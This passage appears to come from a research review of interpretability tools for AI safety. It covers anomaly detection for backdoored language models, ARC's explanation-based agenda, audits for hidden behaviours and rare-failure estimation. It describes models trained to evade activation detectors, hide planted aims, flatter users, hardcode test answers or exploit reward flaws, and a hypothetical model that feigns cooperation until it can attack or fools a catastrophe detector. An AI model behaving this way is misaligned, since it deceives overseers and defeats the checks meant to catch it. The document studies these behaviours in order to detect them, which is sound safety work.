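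Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

| Trigger | Best detector based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide it from an activation detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

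The last row is important because attackers can disguise activations. However, Keenan and colleagues trained that model to evade an activation detector, not functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker who expects it.

They also tested a quirky model that judges whether sums are correct, and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and they scored all test inputs together. Some activation detectors in the study by Johnston and colleagues had also reached 1.0 on addition, despite the shift to harder questions, so this result does not show an advance.

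The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted inputs. When 5% of them contained the trigger, the AUROC for an image model, calculated with the average correlation, fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Speed is a bigger obstacle, since the method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while activation detectors take about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

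They mention a false-alarm rate of 5% on trusted inputs as one way to set the threshold. At that rate, if one input in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 2% of the flagged inputs would be actual anomalies, even if the detector caught every one.

### Whether any detector uses an explanation

None of these detectors contains a simpler model that predicts what the network should do. Activation detectors learn which internal states are typical. Attribution detectors learn which parts usually influence the answer, but not what those parts compute. Autoencoder features only provide a vocabulary for describing internal states. Functional attribution can show that two inputs rely on different weights without identifying either mechanism. The mixed results on quirky models and the good results on backdoors are therefore not evidence for or against Christiano's proposal.

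ARC's plan combines both approaches. According to the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, researchers would first find the features that causally explain why a model performs well on trusted data, then look for outliers among those features instead of the raw activations. An unusual value would then count only if it affected the behaviour in question. A feature might be the product of three activations, which a detector that uses only weighted sums of activations would miss.

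Circuit research provides a small, unplanned test with a real explanation. Based on figures from Zhang and colleagues, the hand-made IOI circuit would catch about 85% of GPT-2 small's mistakes on the task and raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the prompts the model gets right. Since the model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of prompts, at most about 63% of the alarms would be real. That is a respectable rate, but the task uses only a few sentence templates, and experts took a long time to find the circuit.

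### Rare but harmless inputs

The main objection to the proposal is that an explanation fails on any input that the network processes in a new way, whether or not that is harmful. Suppose the network in the trigger example also has a rare condition *r* that rightly makes it output 1. If *r* is as rare as the trigger and neither appears in the trusted inputs, the explanation *c* leaks in the same way on both, so no threshold separates them and half of the alarms are for harmless inputs. With 99 such conditions, only one alarm in 100 would be for the trigger, even if the explanation never failed on ordinary inputs.

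David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that such cases will be common. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond and the AI shoots them down with its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. He expects false alarms even when a robber uses a different type of drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, but Matolcsi doubts that the disagreement means much while nobody has a working algorithm.

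The quirky models provide some evidence on this point, since the normal test questions were also harder than the trusted ones and used different names. Many detectors did poorly under these conditions. Backdoor tests usually draw normal and trusted inputs from the same source, so they provide little evidence about the objection.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied detectors that flag unusual days in simulated records of employees' computer use. A high score could reflect an unusual day, an unusual employee or entries that are hard to predict, so an alarm alone doesn't identify its cause. When the score left out employees' profiles and counted only their actions, the AUROC for telling an insider's days of misuse from that person's other days rose from 0.684 to 0.851. The measured effect of the alarms' explanations also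 depended heavily on how the researcher chose the control.

### ARC's replies

Christiano himself raised the problem in 2022. If no trusted input includes an attempt to steal the diamond, an AI that stops a thief with a clever defence looks as suspicious as one that tampers with the cameras. He gave three replies. First, an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. Second, when the aim is to catch a model turning on its users, it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and examine it more closely. Finally, a second sensor could help distinguish good new reasons from bad ones.

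The second sensor might be a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody steals the diamond or the AI defends it, the diamond's presence explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate. A thief has to fake each reading separately. The detector would check whether the usual explanation accounts for the agreement between the sensors, while allowing new causes for the diamond being there. Christiano thought this plausible for simple explanations but put it aside until ARC had a better account of what explanations are.

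A later ARC proposal, which Matolcsi describes, relies on tampering being fragile. If one deletes half of an honest AI's actions, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If one deletes half of the actions of an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi likes the idea but sees several gaps:

- The number of subsets of actions grows exponentially, though he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
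- An AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, and half of that plan may still produce a consistent picture.
- A thief might tamper with the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Deleting half of the defence then produces an inconsistent picture, so the honest AI looks guilty. ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution.
- Nobody has worked out how explanations would help to decide what to delete.

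ARC also studies an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the right behaviour, and an anomaly is any input on which a faster, untrusted model would disagree with it. The detector has to identify these inputs without running the slow model. The definition is clear, but Matolcsi doubts that it helps to find an explanation. A good chess program and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, yet he can't imagine matching the program's internal values to parts of the search.

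Matolcsi's last objection concerns models that only pretend to be cooperative. Such a model might behave well in training to gain power, and attack later for the same reason. An explanation in terms of gaining power covers both behaviors and never leaks. This is the same problem as with *c* OR *t*, except that the explanation seems to contain no trigger. A narrower explanation would catch the attack but also raise more false alarms, and Matolcsi sees no reason to assume that any level of detail avoids both missed attacks and false alarms.

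These objections are strong against using anomaly detection to block actions automatically. They are weaker if people or other models review the flagged inputs, because a harmless novel input then takes up review time instead of stopping useful work. Nobody can measure how much time such inputs would take up until a detector based on an explanation exists.

### ARC's work since 2025

ARC has since concentrated on the earlier step of finding explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still expects explanations to help define training goals by the causes of good behaviour. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck. He gives ARC about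 a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Someone else who had returned to ARC wrote in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a companion to Matolcsi's post, that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the questions there than in 2025.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, shows how severe the bottleneck is. The largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

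*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes ARC's current goal as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does, by analysing the computation instead of using test runs. ARC has achieved this for the average output of certain wide networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. The paper reporting the result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks and real-world inputs as open problems. Anomaly detection needs a method that handles both and can judge each input instead of only estimating an average.

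Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that analysis can always beat sampling by a certain margin, which might have given AI systems a precise target when searching for such methods. In December 2026, their paper *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. They consider this only a small setback for ARC's wider agenda, because the weaker conjecture that analysis can always at least match sampling still stands. But "analysis" in that conjecture still has no formal definition, so ARC has no precise test of whether a method explains a network or merely predicts it well.

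## What audits, model edits and risk estimates need from an explanation

An anomaly detector uses an explanation's failures. In most other safety work a failure is a mistake, and how much it matters depends on the decision someone bases on the explanation. An auditor looking for hidden aims can tolerate errors that would make a risk estimate unusable, and someone about to edit a model has little use for a score based on interventions other than the planned edit.

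### Audits and what an explanation leaves out

An alignment audit is a search for aims or behaviours that a model's developers did not intend and that the model may conceal. A wrong detail in an explanation wastes some of the auditor's time, but an auditor who relies on an explanation that omits a hidden aim will miss it.

The network with the rare trigger outputs (*a* AND *b*) OR *t*, where *t* is the trigger. Suppose that an output of 1 is harmful, and compare two explanations:

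| Explanation | Wrong on ordinary inputs | Misses a harmful output when the trigger is on |
|---|---|---|
| *a* AND *b* | 0.075% | 75% |
| *a* OR *t* | 24.975% | 0% |

The second explanation is wrong 333 times as often, but only the second would lead an auditor to the trigger. An error measure for audits should therefore depend on the harm that omitted parts can cause:

omission = max over situations *s* of P( network's output is harmful and explanation's is not, given *s* )

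The auditor chooses the situations and should include some that ordinary inputs rarely produce. An explanation that predicts harm on every input would have an omission of 0, so the auditor also needs a limit on false warnings.

Nobody can list every situation in which a language model might misbehave, so researchers plant a behaviour and count how often auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

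Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The table shows how often this happened with different tools:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
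| Many openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change internal states did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points.

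Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped greatly with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits without them and in 8 of 16 with them, because features related to regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, led to success in 14 of 16 audits, and two of the prompting tools led to success in 15.

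No internal tool helped find a model's habit of giving only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. One reason may be that the autoencoders and oracles examined the model's states on 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that depends on who is asking may leave no trace there, just as ordinary inputs rarely activate the trigger. The tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed the habit in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the clue it needed.

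Sometimes the auditor had the right information and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked generic questions and missed the cheating. A low success rate alone therefore does not show whether the explanation omitted something or the auditor used it poorly.

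Human auditors have also found planted aims. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward. All these results probably make auditing look easier than it is, because the researchers knew there was something to find, and in the *AuditBench* experiments they could also pick the right guess out of ten.

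### Edits and their side effects

Someone who edits a model changes its weights or fixes some of its internal values in order to alter its behaviour. The explanation has to predict what the network will do after that particular change. For an edit *e*,

edit error = average over *x* of *D*( explanation under *e*, network under *e* )

where *x* is an input that the edited network will receive. The distance *D* has to cover every output that matters, including those that the edit should leave alone.

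The tolerable error depends on the purpose of the edit. Suppose the trigger network's output 1 is harmful, and an operator tries to prevent it by fixing *c*, the value of *a* AND *b*, at 0. The edited network still outputs 1 on one in 1,000 inputs, which the explanation doesn't predict because it omits the trigger. If the operator can accept at most one harmful output in 10,000 inputs, the error of 0.001 is ten times too large.

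Suppose *c* also determines a second output, which the explanation doesn't cover. Fixing *c* at 0 changes that output on a quarter of inputs, and no score for the first output measures this change. The operator could find a side effect this common by making the edit and testing the result. An explanation is more useful for choosing among many possible edits and for predicting side effects on untested inputs.

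The prompt is the simplest thing to change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used prompt changes in *Would this change your answer?* to evaluate explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, parameter names evidently led Google's Gemma 3 to misstate the range of a function that returns random numbers. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

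The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another language model to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour. The predictor always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a program that describes internal states in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma 3 or a smaller Qwen model, although all three kinds had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours.

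The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them, which someone planning an edit needs to know. Among the changes that affected the behaviour, the verbal descriptions stated the link explicitly in only 0.6% of cases. The experiment excluded tools that intervene on the model, because an intervention could come close to running the test itself. It therefore provides no evidence about explanations built from interventions.

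### Proxy scores and practical tasks

Designers of sparse autoencoders mostly try to recover more of the loss with fewer active features, in the hope that this also produces more useful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, examined whether it does, using over 200 autoencoders and eight measures. Several of the measures test a change and its side effects:

- RAVEL transfers feature values from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. The model should still say that people in Paris speak French.
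- The unlearning test suppresses features that are active on biology texts. The model should do worse on biology questions and as well as before in other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to mix up profession and gender. It deletes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier then recognises professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features linked to one category, which should harm the classifier for that category and no other.

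Better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better results on these tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features together, recovered slightly less of the loss than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features. Larger autoencoders generally recovered more of the loss, but in most designs they were worse at isolating concepts.

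Feature absorption is one way this can happen. A feature for words that start with S might activate on 95% of those words but not on the rest, where more specific features activate instead. The reconstruction can still be excellent, because the specific features supply the missing information. But an edit to the S feature would miss 5% of the words it was meant to affect.

Even in a test of edits, the overall score can hide how an edit failed, which an editor needs to know. RAVEL's overall score averages one score for making the intended change and another for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and an edit that changes everything scores the reverse, so both average 0.5.

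Some of the practical tests are also unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation gave autoencoders lower scores as training progressed when the tests deleted 500 features. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal also gave better autoencoders lower scores when it deleted many features. Chanin concludes that nobody should use these two tests to evaluate autoencoders.

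The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. RAVEL's score for making the intended change averaged 0.676 for one autoencoder, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about 0.075 for a single comparison to be reliable. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the practical tests were supposed to improve on.

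Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five tests, including the two rejected ones. Results on the other three (RAVEL, feature absorption and a test of whether single features match known concepts) still suggest that recovered loss is a poor guide to practical value, but the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *SAEBench* also found that simpler methods without autoencoders did better than any autoencoder on several of the tasks.

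### How low a failure rate has to be

A risk estimate is the probability that a model produces a harmful output on an input from a stated distribution. If a developer can accept at most one expected failure in a million uses, it takes about three million random tests without a failure to support that rate by testing alone.

A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ still leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses. A developer who wants to reduce that chance to 1% needs a rate of about 10⁻⁸, and showing that rate takes 300 million tests without a failure.

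The limit has to be stricter if the inputs in use may differ from those in the tests. Suppose that no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as in testing. Then

failure rate in use ≤ *k* × failure rate in testing

An attacker who always switches the trigger on makes inputs with the trigger 1,000 times as likely, which raises the explanation's error from 0.00075 to 0.75. To keep the error below 10⁻⁶ against such an attacker, the error in testing would have to be below 10⁻⁹.

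An explanation doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a network's harm rate if people check the explanation only by sampling. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which the network and the explanation disagree about whether the output is harmful. The harm rate that the explanation predicts can be wrong by as much as *d*. Confirming that *d* is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million tests, as many as confirming that the harm rate is below 10⁻⁶ by testing the network directly.

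Knowing the network's structure can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a risk. In an example from Neyman and colleagues, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total. Each condition would occur only a few times in that many samples, so a dependable estimate would take several times as many.

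This saving requires the three conditions to be independent. If a common cause with a probability of 10⁻⁹ switches on all three, the true risk is a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million samples have a 99.7% chance of missing the cause. A risk estimate can be accurate despite many errors on individual inputs if those errors cancel, but overlooking a dependence between rare events can make it wrong by orders of magnitude.

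### Estimating low probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 study for ARC, Wu and Hilton tested estimates of this kind against known answers. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and chose tokens that the models rarely output on certain kinds of random text. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs and found that these tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

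The methods took two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then applies importance weights.
- Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. Its better version records the model's last internal state on each ordinary input and splits it into a component that favours the token and a remainder. Combining every component with every remainder turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

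Importance sampling did best, but it tends to return zero if the search finds no suitable input. Activation extrapolation came second and could in principle work even when such inputs are impossible to find. However, it assumes that the component and the remainder are independent, which would be false if a trigger affected both.

The usual distances are unsuitable for judging such estimates. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of 0 is off by only a millionth. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate:

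| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |

Wu and Hilton's loss suits people who worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own loss stays finite at zero, and users can set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

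They also developed a method that approaches a rare output in stages. For example, six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, given the stage before, have a combined probability of one in a million. When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, this method did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, so the ranking of the methods depends on what the estimate is for.

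ARC's later method for wide networks with random weights works especially well for rare events. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30%, while sampling with the same budget would do worse than always guessing zero.

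That would be accurate enough for the developer who can accept one failure in a million, but training can create rare dependencies that the method doesn't track. Hilton writes that for most of the larger trained networks in *AlgZoo*, including the one with 432 parameters, merely matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough. According to Winer, ARC hopes eventually to estimate a powerful model's probability of catastrophic failure and then train the model to lower that probability.

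Such an estimate also requires a program that recognises catastrophes. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, assumes this detector exists and discusses how to estimate a probability below 1 in 10,000 when there is only enough computing power for 10,000 inputs. Neyman and colleagues warn that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The estimate would then be correct for detected catastrophes but far too low for actual ones.

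### Whether to measure faithfulness at all

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability tools by their results on downstream tasks, the practical jobs people want them for. One developer of causal scrubbing argued for this in a later retrospective. The developer still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of its kind, but thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. If such explanations are out of reach, measuring faithfulness matters little. The developer suggested tasks such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

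*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritized research on them.

Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they defend measuring it because they want to prevent "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. On their approach, an explanation can be worth having even if it fails on some inputs, and it may be perfectly faithful on others. The explanation's intended use can determine which distance measure and which interventions to choose.

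The benchmark results support the first position against general-purpose scores. Recovered loss poorly predicted which autoencoder would work best in practice, and a language model with access to internal tools was often no better at auditing than one without them.

But downstream tasks are proxies too. Tools that helped to find planted behaviours gave no advantage in predicting natural ones, and autoencoders with less training scored better on two of the practical tests. A poor result also doesn't show what went wrong. The auditor that missed the cheating programmer had access to relevant features, so a more faithful explanation might not have helped.

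For a planned edit, the two positions lead to the same test, which is to compare the explanation's prediction with the edited network's behaviour. This measures faithfulness under the one intervention that matters and is also the practical task. In an audit, the most important case is a behaviour that nobody knows about, so finding planted behaviours is only indirect evidence that the audit would find it. Measuring what the explanation omits is still useful, because it can show, before anyone has seen an example, that unexplained parts of the network could cause harm.
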